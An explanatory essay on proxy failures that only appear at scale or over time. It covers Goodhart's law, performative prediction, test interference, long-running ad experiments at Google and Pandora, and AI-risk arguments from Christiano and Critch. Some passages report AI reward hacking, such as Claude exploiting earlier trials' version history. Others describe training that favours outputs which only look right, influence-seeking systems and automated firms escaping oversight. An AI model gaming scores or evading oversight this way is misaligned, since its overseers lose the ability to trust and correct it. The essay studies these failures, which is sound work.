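# Proxy failures that appear only at deployment scale or over long periods

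## What a proxy failure is and what short tests measure

In a proxy failure, a measured quantity (the proxy) holds steady or improves while what the system's makers or users wanted from it (the target) gets worse. Automated systems rely on proxies almost everywhere, because software can count clicks or passed tests but cannot directly measure whether readers are satisfied or a program does its job. Many proxies look sound in a two-week trial with a small share of users, but some of these fail after months of use, or once the system serves a whole population or interacts with other automated systems.

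### Goodhart's law

A university department wants good research, but quality is hard to measure, so it counts publications. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth describes how this can go wrong. At first the research improves. But researchers have limited time, and the count doesn't reflect how original or significant a paper is, so they begin to publish many variations of the same paper, which keeps raising the count as the research gets worse.

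Neth also gives a small numerical model. The target is the sum of two things that matter, x and y, and the proxy is x alone. Limited resources keep 2^x + 2^y from exceeding 20. If x and y both start at 3, their sum is 6, and x can rise to about 3.58 before y has to fall. The sum is then 6.58, and anyone who checked at that point would find that proxy and target had improved together. Raising x further requires lowering y. When x reaches its maximum of about 4.25, y is zero and the sum is 4.25, well below the starting value. If x and y both start at 2, the same optimization also ends at 4.25, a slight gain on the initial sum of 4. A crude proxy can therefore do good or harm, depending on the starting point and on how far the optimization goes.

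*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a baseline for judging whether a proxy has made results worse in reinforcement learning, a training method in which software learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. The baseline is a base policy, meaning some ordinary way of behaving, and a reward counts as a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward under that policy. The proxy fails if optimizing it leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy, so merely mediocre results don't count as failure. In the paper's traffic simulator, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes because the two go together in ordinary driving. When the researchers trained software on speed alone, the correlation broke down and commutes were worse than under the base policy. For a commercial product, the natural baseline is the version it replaced.

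The term "proxy failure" comes from John, Caldwell and colleagues' *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (2024). They use it more loosely, for any divergence between a proxy and its goal, and stress that it can happen without anyone intending to cheat.

Economists ran into the problem in the 1970s. Central banks wanted to control inflation and chose to steer by the money supply, each picking the measure of money that had tracked incomes most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown was most extreme for the measures that the banks had picked. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, remarked that year that any pattern seen in the statistics tends to break down once the authorities lean on it "for control purposes". He meant it as a throwaway line, according to a first-person account that a central-banking blog reposted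 as *Goodhart’s law* (2018). The wording that most people now quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is not his. FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, traces it to Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on audits of British universities. (Strathern's "target" is the number that people have to hit, in other words the proxy.)

The most useful refinement for understanding late failures is extremal Goodhart, a category from *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018). A proxy tracks its target across the range in which people observed it, but optimization pushes the system out of that range, and the old relationship no longer holds. This can happen because a simplified formula was close enough only for the observed cases, or because the world or the measuring instrument works differently beyond a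 boundary. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so its readings stop predicting damage when the damage is greatest. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this kind of failure as harder to anticipate than ordinary noise in a measure, because the change is sharp and comes as the system scales up.

Two mathematical results link the severity of a proxy failure to the distribution of the proxy's errors and to the capability of the optimizer. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats the proxy as the target plus an error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, Goodhart's law is only weak. If very large errors are common enough (a power law with a thicker tail than the target's), a higher proxy tends to go with a lower target among the top scores. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that some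 proxy with modest information about the true goal can improve on present performance if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. But a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a proxy brings about catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information.

### Recommenders, trading algorithms and AI agents

A recommender system chooses which items to show a user and in what order. According to *Bridging Systems* (2023), most recommender systems on social media optimize for engagement, meaning recorded activity such as clicks, comments, reactions and time spent. They estimate how likely a user is to engage with each item and put those with the highest estimates near the top. Engineers know that engagement is a proxy. *Privacy-Aware Recommender Systems Challenge on Twitter's Home Timeline* (2020) states that such systems often optimize a proxy metric instead of the business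 objective itself, such as revenue or user retention. How good the proxy is depends on whose goal it stands in for. Several platforms kept some users on a roughly chronological feed for long periods, and *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) reports that those users spent substantially less time on the platform and were less likely to stay, with the effects lasting months or years. Engagement ranking therefore works for a company that wants to keep its users, but retention figures don't show whether it leaves those users better informed or more content.

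A trading algorithm decides what to buy or sell, when and in what quantity, and sends its orders to an exchange without a person approving each one. Some of these programs trade for profit, and their owners commonly judge them on short-term gains. Others carry out a large order for an investor, such as selling a big block of shares without driving the price down. How far the price moves depends on the market's liquidity, which is how much people can trade without changing the price much. Liquidity is hard to observe directly, so a program may estimate it from recent trading volume and sell faster when volume is high. In calm markets, high volume usually means there are plenty of willing buyers.

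An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to take many actions in sequence to complete a task. A coding agent, for example, reads files, edits them, runs the program and responds to the result. The usual proxy is a grader's score. For code, the grader may run a set of tests; for a research summary, it may be a second AI model with a written list of criteria. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes between an agent's final report that it has booked a flight and a reservation in the database, which is what the customer wanted. Training also relies on proxies. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists human ratings, labels from other AI models and automatic checks as sources of the reward.

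Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the scorer's designers did not intend. A score can also be too low. Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking test as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy, though Anthropic judged that its solution would have left the user better off.

### Testing before launch

The easiest test to run is an offline test set, a fixed collection of inputs with rules for scoring the outputs. Developers can run it thousands of times without involving users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which the company published after withdrawing a ChatGPT update, describes the company's offline scores as a proxy for how useful the model is. Anthropic warns that automated tests can create false confidence when they do not match real patterns of use. Expert trials are meant to catch some of the problems that the scores miss.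 OpenAI's specialists spend significant time with each new model in what they call "vibe checks".

An A/B test gives randomly chosen users the new version and compares them with users of the old one. OpenAI runs one on a small number of ChatGPT users and compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two side-by-side answers users prefer, and patterns of use. If the results look good, a staged release follows. One schedule in *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) releases to 1 percent of users, then 5, 20 and 50, and an hourly check reverses the release if a metric gets significantly worse.

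Xu, Duan and Huang (2018) report in *SQR* that LinkedIn ran over 5,000 experiments a year, and that an average experiment went through four stages of about six days each. They thought this inefficient because the variance of the measured difference depends on how users are split. If a share q of users gets the new version, the variance is proportional to 1/(q(1−q)), which is about 21 when q is 5 percent and 4 when q is 50 percent. An even split therefore has roughly a fifth of the variance. Waiting longer than a week added little precision for almost all of LinkedIn's metrics. They advised moving to 50 percent as soon as the risk looked small and staying there for at least a week, or longer if users were still getting used to the change.

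That is sound advice for measuring an immediate effect, but it doesn't help measure one that takes six months to build. To measure slow effects, LinkedIn could use a holdout group, a small share of users (5 percent, for example) kept on the old version, usually for more than a month. Xu and colleagues observed that these holdouts were becoming popular, but that in most cases the company eventually ended them without learning anything.

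Short tests are the norm elsewhere too. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) cites a finding from 13 organizations that most experiments run two weeks or less. The industry participants whose views it collects all agreed that their platforms prioritize quarterly or yearly outcomes. They also agreed that experiments long enough to observe those outcomes directly would be infeasible, so they measure the short-run effect and extrapolate.

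### More users and more time

Deployment exceeds a test in both scale and horizon. Deployment scale is the number of users, copies and interactions that a system has in real use. The horizon is the length of time, or the number of steps, over which the system acts or its effects build up. A test can come close to deployment in one and fall far short in the other. LinkedIn's week at 50 percent is within a factor of two of full scale but covers only seven days. A holdout group can be kept for a year while nearly everyone else has the new version, but its members still live among those other users and read what they write. Statisticians call it interference when one person's outcome depends on the treatment that others receive. A comparison between the groups can then misstate the effect of a full launch.

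A company may run one copy of an AI agent for thousands of steps, or thousands of copies for a few steps each. Anthropic recommends starting every trial from a clean environment because leftovers from earlier trials distort the scores. In some internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by examining the version history from earlier trials. The recommendation is sound for measurement, but copies in real use may well share files and accounts, and isolated trials don't test that.

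### Proxy failure, bug or inability

People dispute whether several of the best-known late failures were proxy failures, because other kinds of problems look much the same from outside. A bug makes the code do something its programmers did not intend, and fixing the code solves the problem without changing the proxy. In a proxy failure, the system works as built, and the solution is to change the proxy or optimize it less hard.

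Inability means that the system cannot do the task, so any reasonable score falls along with the target. *How Fast Do Agents Rot* (2026) explains the collapse of long agent runs as inability. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it completes n steps with probability p^n. At 99 percent per step, that is about 90 percent over 10 steps and 37 percent over 100. Real runs do not follow the formula exactly. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, cites evidence that failures cluster at particular stages. It also separates compounding error from goal drift, in which the agent's objective shifts during the run. For instance, software that condenses a long record to save space may drop a safety rule that has not come up for a while. If the agent then breaks the rule but still finishes the job, its completion score stays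 high, so this is a proxy failure.

Faults in scoring are hard to classify. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42 percent on CORE-Bench, a test of whether agents can reproduce published research results, which looked like inability. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grader rejected 96.12 when the expected answer was 96.124991…, that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks were impossible to reproduce exactly. After repairs, and with a less restrictive setup for the agent, the score was 95 percent. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found tasks in its own benchmark where agents were instructed to reach a certain threshold but got credit only for exceeding it, so models that followed the stated goal scored lower than models that ignored it. This was a bug in the grader, but it was also a proxy failure for anyone who picked a model by its score.

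Classifying a case therefore requires knowing what the proxy did while the target got worse, and which repair worked. Comparing a news feed with a stock exchange requires the same five facts about each: what the proxy and the target were, which test people ran beforehand, what appeared later and when, how long detection took, and how they corrected the problem. The gap between the end of the test and the first sign of trouble roughly indicates whether a longer test would have helped. The time to detection shows how long the proxy still seemed to be working to the people watching it.

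## Four reasons a test can miss a failure

A test can miss a failure because it was too short, which is the only case where a longer test helps. It may also have had too few trials to catch a rare failure. It may have covered one system by itself, or a small share of users, when the failure starts only once the system interacts with other systems or reaches everyone. Or it may have recorded the wrong quantity, in which case more time and more users would not have helped. Real tests often have several of these faults at once, but the arithmetic and the remedy differ for each.

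### Too few trials

Suppose a developer runs a system n times and it never fails. If each run fails with probability p, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. The usual convention rules out any p that would make this chance smaller than 5 percent. The largest remaining p satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the largest remaining p is about 3/n.

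Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it for n above 30 to surgeons, who often read reports of operations with no complications. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a certain complication cannot rule out a rate of 3 percent.

After 10,000 clean runs, the developer can exclude only failure rates above about 1 in 3,300. If the true rate is 1 in 20,000, the chance that all 10,000 runs succeed is (1 − 1/20,000)^10,000, or about e^(−0.5), which is 61 percent. If people then use the system 100 million times a day, it will fail about 5,000 times a day. The developer would have needed about 60,000 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure in testing.

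The bound should not be used as a forecast of the failure rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper 95 percent bounds, which people use to be cautious, can backfire when they go into later predictions or decisions. Here a planner who took the bound as the expected rate would prepare for 30,000 failures a day, six times the real number, while one who assumed a rate of zero from the clean record would prepare for none. The paper recommends using all prior knowledge of the system and carrying the full range of uncertainty through to the decision.

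The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use. If the developer ran 100 prompts 100 times each, the 10,000 runs provide little evidence about other prompts. For a fault that depends on the prompt, n is closer to 100 and the bound is closer to 3 percent.

Whether a rare failure amounts to a proxy failure depends on how much damage it does. A pass rate of 99.995 percent would look excellent, but the system leaves its users worse off if one failure does more harm than the other 19,999 uses do good. A staged release to 1 percent of the traffic would expose this kind of fault quickly, provided that somebody recognizes it, because a million uses on the first day would produce about 50 failures. This works well for minor failures, such as wrong opening hours, but badly for serious ones, such as deleted databases, because real users still suffer those 50 failures.

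### Too short a test

Adding users to a test doesn't reveal a loss that hasn't happened yet. Suppose a change to a news feed immediately raises visits by 2 percent but also slowly puts people off. A simple model of the loss after time t is L(1 − e^(−t/T)), where L is the final loss and T sets how quickly it arrives. About 63 percent of the loss has occurred after time T, and 95 percent after 3T. If L is 5 percent and T is three months, the net effect after t months is 2 − 5(1 − e^(−t/3)) percent.

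| Time since launch | Net effect at that moment | Average effect since launch |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | +1.3% | +1.6% |
| 1.5 months | 0.0% | +0.9% |
| 3 months | −1.2% | +0.2% |
| 6 months | −2.3% | −0.8% |
| 12 months | −2.9% | −1.8% |

A two-week test shows a clear gain. The slow loss cancels the immediate gain at t = 3 × ln(5/3) months, or a little over a month and a half. After that the net effect is negative, and it eventually settles at a loss of 3 percent.

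The last column matters because an A/B test usually reports an average over its whole length. That average stays positive for about 3.4 months, more than twice as long as the effect itself does. A company that ran the test for a full quarter and compared total visits would still see a small gain, and might well launch.

Platforms often try to solve this problem by extrapolating from the early data. In the first days, however, the loss grows almost in a straight line with slope L/T, so the data mostly reveal that ratio rather than L and T separately. If the final loss were 1.5 percent and T were 0.9 months, the ratio would be the same as in the earlier example, but the loss would never outweigh the 2 percent gain, so the company would be right to launch. After two weeks, the loss would be 0.60 percent, compared with 0.71 percent in the earlier example. To distinguish a permanent gain from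 a permanent loss, the test would have to measure a difference of about a tenth of a percentage point, and the analyst would still be relying on the assumed shape of the curve. A two-week test can't detect a loss that starts only in the third week.

These numbers are invented, and L and T for a real product have to come from experiments that run for months or years. The model does show that a test can measure an effect very precisely and still be too short to detect that the effect later changes sign. This is compatible with LinkedIn's finding that waiting longer than a week added little precision for most of its metrics.

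### Tested alone or on a small share

Interference can distort an A/B test. Suppose two holiday flats on the same street each get ten bookings a month. The booking site raises its fee on one of them, and one guest books the other flat instead. The comparison is now nine bookings against eleven, an apparent loss of two per flat, even though the guest still booked. If the site raises the fee on both flats and everyone still wants to come, each flat keeps its ten bookings, so the true effect of the change is zero.

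Holtz, Lobel and colleagues measured this kind of interference at Airbnb in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (2020). They sorted listings into clusters of close substitutes, based on which listings people viewed in the same search session. In a random quarter of the clusters, they assigned a fee change listing by listing, as in an ordinary A/B test. In the rest, they gave every listing in a cluster the same assignment, so guests had fewer similar listings with a different fee to switch to. Comparing the two designs, they estimated that interference accounted for about a third of the fall in bookings measured in the ordinary test. They treat that as a lower bound. A second experiment, on the prices Airbnb suggests to hosts, was less conclusive. The ordinary design showed a statistically significant loss of bookings and the clustered one did not, but the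 difference between the two could have been due to chance.

The ordinary test at Airbnb exaggerated a harm, but launch decisions suffer more when a test exaggerates a benefit. The clearest example is a French labour-market experiment. *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) reports on job placement help for young, educated job seekers in 235 local labour markets. The researchers randomly chose what share of job seekers in each market to assign to the programme, from none to all, and then randomly chose the individuals. After eight months, those assigned to the programme were significantly more likely to have a stable job than those who were not. But the advantage faded, and part of it arose because job seekers outside the programme lost out on jobs, especially where jobs were scarce. The net benefit was very small. An evaluator who compared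 only assigned and unassigned job seekers in one town would have reported a success.

A launch can also change the data people use to judge the system. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it predicts. A prediction can instead make itself false. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, give the example of a traffic service whose forecast of light traffic on a road attracts drivers to it.

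Their notation makes it easy to see what a test leaves out. Call the model now in use φ and the proposed one θ. D(φ) is the data that people generate while φ is in use, and Risk(θ, D) is the average error of θ on data D. An offline test measures Risk(θ, D(φ)), the new model's error in the old model's world. After the launch, the error is

Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

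The bracket is the effect of the launch on the data, which an offline test cannot measure. A small live trial can sometimes measure it, depending on how the launch affects the data. If a bank tries its model on 1 percent of applicants, it will see the extra defaults, because each borrower responds to his or her own interest rate. A traffic service that tries its forecast on 1 percent of drivers will see almost no effect, because that is too few cars to fill a road.

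Companies usually respond to changed data by retraining the model. Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show the effect of doing this repeatedly, and the same mathematics applies to a video platform. Suppose viewers click on a certain kind of video 70 percent of the time when the platform doesn't promote it. The platform displays videos more prominently the higher their predicted click rate, and each percentage point of prediction above 50 raises the actual rate by a quarter of a point. A model trained on clicks from before the promotion predicts 70 percent, but once it is in use, viewers click 75 percent of the time. The retrained model predicts 75 percent, and the actual rate rises to 76.25 percent. With repeated retraining, the predicted and actual rates both settle at about 76.7 percent.

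Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, meaning that retraining it on the data it generates gives the same model back. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to an echo chamber, because nothing in the new data contradicts the model. But the model can score better by predicting 90 percent, which leads viewers to click 80 percent of the time. The prediction is now ten points off, yet the average squared error falls from about 0.179 to 0.170, because lopsided behaviour is easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as distinct from learning. If the platform uses prediction error as a proxy for knowing what viewers like, it can lower the error by changing what viewers do.

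*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, cautions against treating all this as Goodhart's law under a new name. The traffic example supports this, because the forecast goes wrong even if nobody is optimizing it.

Retraining settled in the video example because each correction was a quarter of the one before. Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that, for well-behaved error functions, retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. If the response is too strong, retraining may never settle.

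Two booksellers' pricing programs had a feedback factor greater than one. Michael Eisen, a biologist at Berkeley, described them in 2011 in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*. A researcher in his lab wanted a copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print classic on fruit flies. Amazon listed used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. Eisen followed the prices daily and worked out their pricing rules. Once a day, the seller profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new price.

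Each rule makes commercial sense. Profnath apparently wanted to be the cheapest by a small margin. Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't own the book and hoped its good customer ratings would attract a buyer at a price high enough to cover buying a copy elsewhere. Both rules are also harmless when the rival's price is fixed. If the rival charges $100, profnath's rule sets a price of $99.83 and bordeebook's sets $127.06, and neither price changes after that.

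Together they multiply the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, each day, so it doubles about every three days. In ten days, bordeebook's price rose from about $2.2 million to its peak of $23,698,655.93 on April 18. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23 and bordeebook's followed to $134.97, evidently because somebody had noticed. At the same daily rate, a price of $134.97 would take about 51 days to reach that peak.

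The two sellers wanted to sell a book at a profit, and each used a program that set its price at a fixed ratio to the other's as a proxy for a competitive price. Both ratios held throughout. Eisen doesn't report whether either seller had tested its program, but a year's trial against a fixed price would have found no problem, while a week with both programs running would have shown the price rising fivefold. The danger comes from the combination of rules. If both sellers had used profnath's rule, the price would have halved in about 200 days. If one seller uses profnath's rule and the other marks up profnath's price by more than 0.17 percent, the price rises without limit. The US stock market crash of May 2010 raises the question of whether interactions among many trading programs can cause similar failures.

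### Recording the wrong thing

John Wentworth, who writes on AI alignment, describes an imaginary software executive in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). The executive is worried about bugs and pays developers for changes that reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers learn to suppress the messages, so the software fails silently. Customers have at least as much trouble as before, and probably more over time, because hidden problems go unfixed.

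A larger or longer test wouldn't help the executive. With a hundred times as many users, the random error in the dashboard's average would shrink to a tenth, but it would still be an average of messages. If the scheme ran for five years, the dashboard would show improvement for five years. The test is biased, and a larger sample reduces only the variance. Extra data can even do harm, because a narrower margin of error makes people more confident in the wrong number. The executive needs a different measurement, such as asking customers, or breaking the software on purpose to see whether the dashboard registers it.

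Wentworth thinks a common way of training AI models, in which people rate outputs and training favours the highly rated ones, works like the dashboard. It fixes some problems and makes the remaining ones harder to see, since an output that merely looks right earns the same rating as one that is right. In his view, this can happen without the model trying to deceive anyone, because training selects for whatever mistakes the raters systematically overlook.

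Sometimes testers miss a failure because they never thought to ask about it, even though nobody hid it. In another of Wentworth's examples, an AI model designs a cheap fusion generator that works as promised. The user checks that it produces power but never asks whether someone could turn it into a bomb.

Leaded petrol combined several of these faults. It solved a real problem by making engines run more smoothly. Wentworth argues that a test would have had to run for decades, at large scale, to find the harm to people. That is true, but the test would also have had to measure more than how the engines ran, because even fifty years of engine records would not have revealed the lead in children's blood.

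### From proxy failures to catastrophe

The book's price returned to about $100 and nobody was hurt. In *What failure looks like*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) argues that failures of this general kind could add up to a catastrophe. He starts with the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. Reducing reported crime is easier to pursue by trial and error than preventing crime, and persuading someone is easier than helping them find out what is true. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so it widens the gap between what society can measure and what it wants.

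Christiano expects people to respond sensibly at first, by improving proxies that have gone wrong and adding restrictions. But as the systems become more complex, the patching becomes too hard for unaided human reasoning, so people leave that to trial and error too and judge the patches by another measurable proxy. Eventually, the combined effect of millions of systems pursuing simple goals hinders large-scale reform. There may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people do get richer for a while.

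The second half of his argument describes a more sudden failure. Training may produce systems that seek influence for its own sake, and these would score well because scoring well is a good way to gain influence. Christiano says he doesn't know how common they would be. Such systems would behave usefully until a war, a disaster or a cyberattack left society unable to recover from many automated systems failing together. They would then have no more reason to cooperate. He adds that if people are good at stopping small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would prompt a serious response.

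*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, a 2021 essay by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, describes a failure that doesn't require any particular system to go wrong. Critch imagines companies that automate their management because those without automation fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with one another, produce cheap goods that please everyone, and gradually escape human oversight. Eventually they use up resources that people need to live. He then retells the story with engineers automated before managers, and again with banks that keep up with the companies instead of dropping out. The ending stays the same because competitive pressure drives the process, whoever carries out each step. Repairing or shutting down one system or company therefore doesn't stop it. Critch proposes work on the pressure itself and on how the systems interact, in addition to work on individual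 systems. The booksellers are a small example of the same structure, although there a single seller could end the spiral by resetting one price.

The usual reply is that people correct failures they can see. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) calls this principle iterative deployment. It argues that if AI progresses in a continuous series of steps, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one in real use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives new evidence for this. Limited internal use of a long-running model exposed failures that the company's existing tests had missed. The company paused access, built new tests from what it had seen, added monitoring and then restored limited access.

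Carl Shulman, another researcher, made a related objection in a comment on Christiano's essay. He thinks the long, slow middle of the story is unstable. If people have fairly well-aligned AI systems, he argues, they will promptly use them to build better ones and to undo things like manipulative click-maximizing. If people can no longer undo such things, they will quickly lose almost all control. Christiano thought people would most likely avoid catastrophe, and his essay describes what he expected if they did not.

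Wentworth accepts that iteration works in most fields, and concludes that the danger lies mainly where it breaks down because problems stay hidden, nobody knows what to look for, or feedback takes decades. *Creating worlds where iterative alignment succeeds* (2022) objects that this treats the circumstances as fixed, when present choices partly determine whether iteration will be possible. That seems right, and it means developers can build or neglect the ability to monitor and withdraw a system. Fortune (2025) also reported an objection by Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, that the company's position sets the burden of proof in favour of releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. A slow loss or a badly chosen measure would not produce such evidence in time.

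Even a visible failure may be impossible to reverse. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano described a world that has delegated its work to 100 billion AI workers. Nobody has an alternative to them, and most of those acting in that world, including the AI workers, would not want to undo the change.

Someone who argues that proxy failures will lead to catastrophe therefore has to show that the failures will stay hidden or become too hard to reverse before anyone repairs them, and that they are so widespread or connected that local repairs won't be enough. Critch's version of the argument also requires that whoever slows down first loses out to competitors, and that regulation can't change this.

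Those who rely on iteration have to show that a failure will appear in something people watch while they can still withdraw the system, and that the repair will remove the cause and not just the symptom. This is easiest for frequent, mild failures, such as 5,000 wrong answers a day. It is harder for a loss that takes years to build, because a company and its customers may depend on the product by then. It is hardest when the recorded quantity is wrong, because the records used to guide the repair then show no problem. The price of the fly book came to light because a researcher wanted to buy a copy, and many systems have similar outsiders who encounter the target directly. The case for iteration depends heavily on whether a given system has such people, and on whether anyone who can change the system listens to them.

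## Randomized experiments that ran for months or years

The slow-loss formula shows that an early gain can turn into a permanent loss, but only long experiments can establish whether this happens in real products and how long it takes. Companies rarely publish such experiments. Several of the published ones concern advertising, where short tests can mislead. A site that shows more ads earns more the same day, but any loss comes later, as users stop noticing the ads or stop visiting.

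A search engine's share of all queries can mislead a company in the same way. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*, a paper from Microsoft, points out that when the engine's results get worse, its share rises at first because people search more, but later more people abandon the engine.

### Google search ads

Google wanted lasting revenue, and its proxy was the revenue that a change to its ads earned during an ordinary A/B test. The two can diverge because users learn from the ads they see. After seeing many poor ads, people become less inclined to click on any ad, which Google's researchers call ads blindness. Good ads make people more inclined to click. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, traced both effects to the quality of the ads people had already seen or clicked, including the pages the ads led to.

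Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang explain in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* that running an A/B test for longer didn't work as a way to measure ads blindness, because seasonal changes can hide it. Suppose the old version of the page gets 100 ad clicks per thousand searches, and a new version with more ads gets 110 in its first week. Over the next three months, users of the new version learn to ignore ads, which reduces its clicks by 2. Meanwhile the holiday season begins, advertisers have more to offer, and the extra ads would now add 12 clicks instead of 10 among users who had never seen them. The new version therefore still gets 110 clicks, and an analyst would wrongly conclude that users had not learned to ignore ads.

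The direct effect of a change shifts with the seasons and with updates to other parts of Google's systems, and even small shifts can hide the learned effect. The team found it basically impossible to correct for this with a statistical model, because too many factors might matter and it was hard to predict which would interact with the change under test. The learned effect was also so small that the model's estimate would have depended heavily on its assumptions, giving managers little reason to risk revenue on it.

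Their first solution was to add a post-period after the treatment, when both groups get the same version but users stay in their original groups. This is an A/A test, which companies normally use to look for faults in their experiment software. Here, any difference in clicking must come from what the groups saw earlier. In the example, both groups now see the old number of ads, and the group that has learned to ignore them clicks 98 times per thousand searches instead of 100. A similar comparison before the treatment checks that the groups started out alike.

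A post-period gives no result until the treatment ends, which can take several months. To track learning during the treatment, the team ran a second experiment alongside the first. Each day, it showed the new version to a different random set of users, drawn from a large pool who saw the old version on nearly all other days. On any given day, the long-exposed users and the newly assigned ones see the same version in the same season, so they differ only in past exposure. At the end of the third month in the example, the new users click 112 times and the long-exposed ones 110, and the difference of 2 is due to learned behaviour. The comparison requires only that past exposure have a lasting effect, so it could also suit AI agents that keep a memory.

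Hohnhold and colleagues plotted how users' willingness to click responded to ten changes in the number and ranking of ads. In each case it moved gradually towards a new level, and exponential curves with a single learning rate fitted all ten reasonably well. A company that knows this rate from older studies can estimate the final size of a slow loss much sooner. Google also built models that predicted the learned effect from ad quality, though it had few studies to build them on because each one usually took about three months. Changes to page layout were much harder to model.

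Google tracked users by cookies, small files that a website stores in the browser and that people sometimes delete. Others asked whether the results were only due to something unusual about cookies that survive for months. The researchers replied that such a bias was unlikely to vary with the quality of the ads, and that stronger treatments had produced larger effects. This is a good defence of the direction of the effect but a less convincing one of its size, since people who keep their cookies may learn faster or slower than everyone else.

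In 2011 Google changed the formula that ranks competing ads to account for the long-term effect of showing each one. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50 percent over two years. Google's researchers report that this was good for both users and the business, but their summary gives no revenue figures. They are describing their own success, though the company did take some risk by acting on their evidence.

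### Ads on Pandora

The internet radio service Pandora ran a longer experiment, from June 2014 to April 2016. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for almost 35 million listeners. Nine groups, each with 1 percent of listeners, heard three, four or six ad breaks an hour. The breaks had one ad, two ads, or alternated between one and two. A control group of 10 percent kept the usual schedule of four breaks an hour, alternating between one and two ads. Pandora kept listeners in the same group for all 21 months and randomly assigned new listeners to groups as they signed up.

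The table gives average listening hours in the final month, with the control group set at 100. The number in brackets is how many ads per hour the group actually heard.

| Interruptions per hour | One ad each | One and two in turn | Two ads each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 101.8 (2.7) | 100.7 (3.2) | 99.8 (3.7) |
| 4 | 101.1 (3.1) | 99.8 (3.6) | 98.2 (4.3) |
| 6 | 99.9 (3.6) | 98.6 (4.3) | 97.1 (5.0) |

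The groups differed less in the number of ads they heard than the schedules suggest, because Pandora didn't always have a suitable ad to play and changed only its mobile app, which carried about 80 percent of listening. Even so, listening hours fell almost linearly, by about 2.1 percent for each additional ad per hour. Three breaks of two ads had nearly the same effect as six breaks of one.

These differences took 12 to 15 months to develop fully. A 1 percent increase in ads reduced listening by about 0.02 percent early in the experiment and by 0.07 percent at the end. An experiment of a month or two could have understated listeners' sensitivity by a factor of three.

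Goli and colleagues suggest that the response was slow because listeners need time to notice a modest change in the number of ads, which is less obvious than a price change, and because listening is a habit that adjusts gradually. The way people cut back fits both explanations. About 18 percent of the lost hours came from people listening for less time on the days they used Pandora. Another 42 percent came from people using it on fewer days, and 40 percent from people who didn't use it at all in the final month. A commuter may put up with the ads until the end of the drive but choose something else on a later morning.

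It is less clear that a short test would have led Pandora to the wrong decision. One more ad per hour was an increase of about 28 percent over the control group's 3.6. After the long-run loss of listening, the total number of ads heard would still rise by about 25 percent, compared with the 27 percent that the early estimate would have predicted. The short test would therefore have badly underestimated the lost listening but correctly predicted that listeners would hear more ads in total. Judging the decision would also require knowing the prices that advertisers pay and the future value of the listeners who left, and Pandora's agreement with the researchers ruled out publishing a full cost-benefit analysis. They could report that each extra ad per hour raised the share of listeners with a $4.99 ad-free subscription by about 0.14 percentage points and the share who had stopped listening by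 0.34 points.

Old records would have been a poor substitute for the experiment. When the researchers compared the same control-group listeners 20 months apart, they estimated a loss of hours nearly three times as large as the experiment had shown. One likely reason is that advertisers limit how often a person can hear the same ad, so someone who listens all day runs out of ads. Heavy listening then causes a low ad rate, but in the records the low ad rate appears to cause the heavy listening. The estimate for subscriptions even had the wrong sign, suggesting that more ads would reduce them.

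### Notifications on Facebook and Instagram

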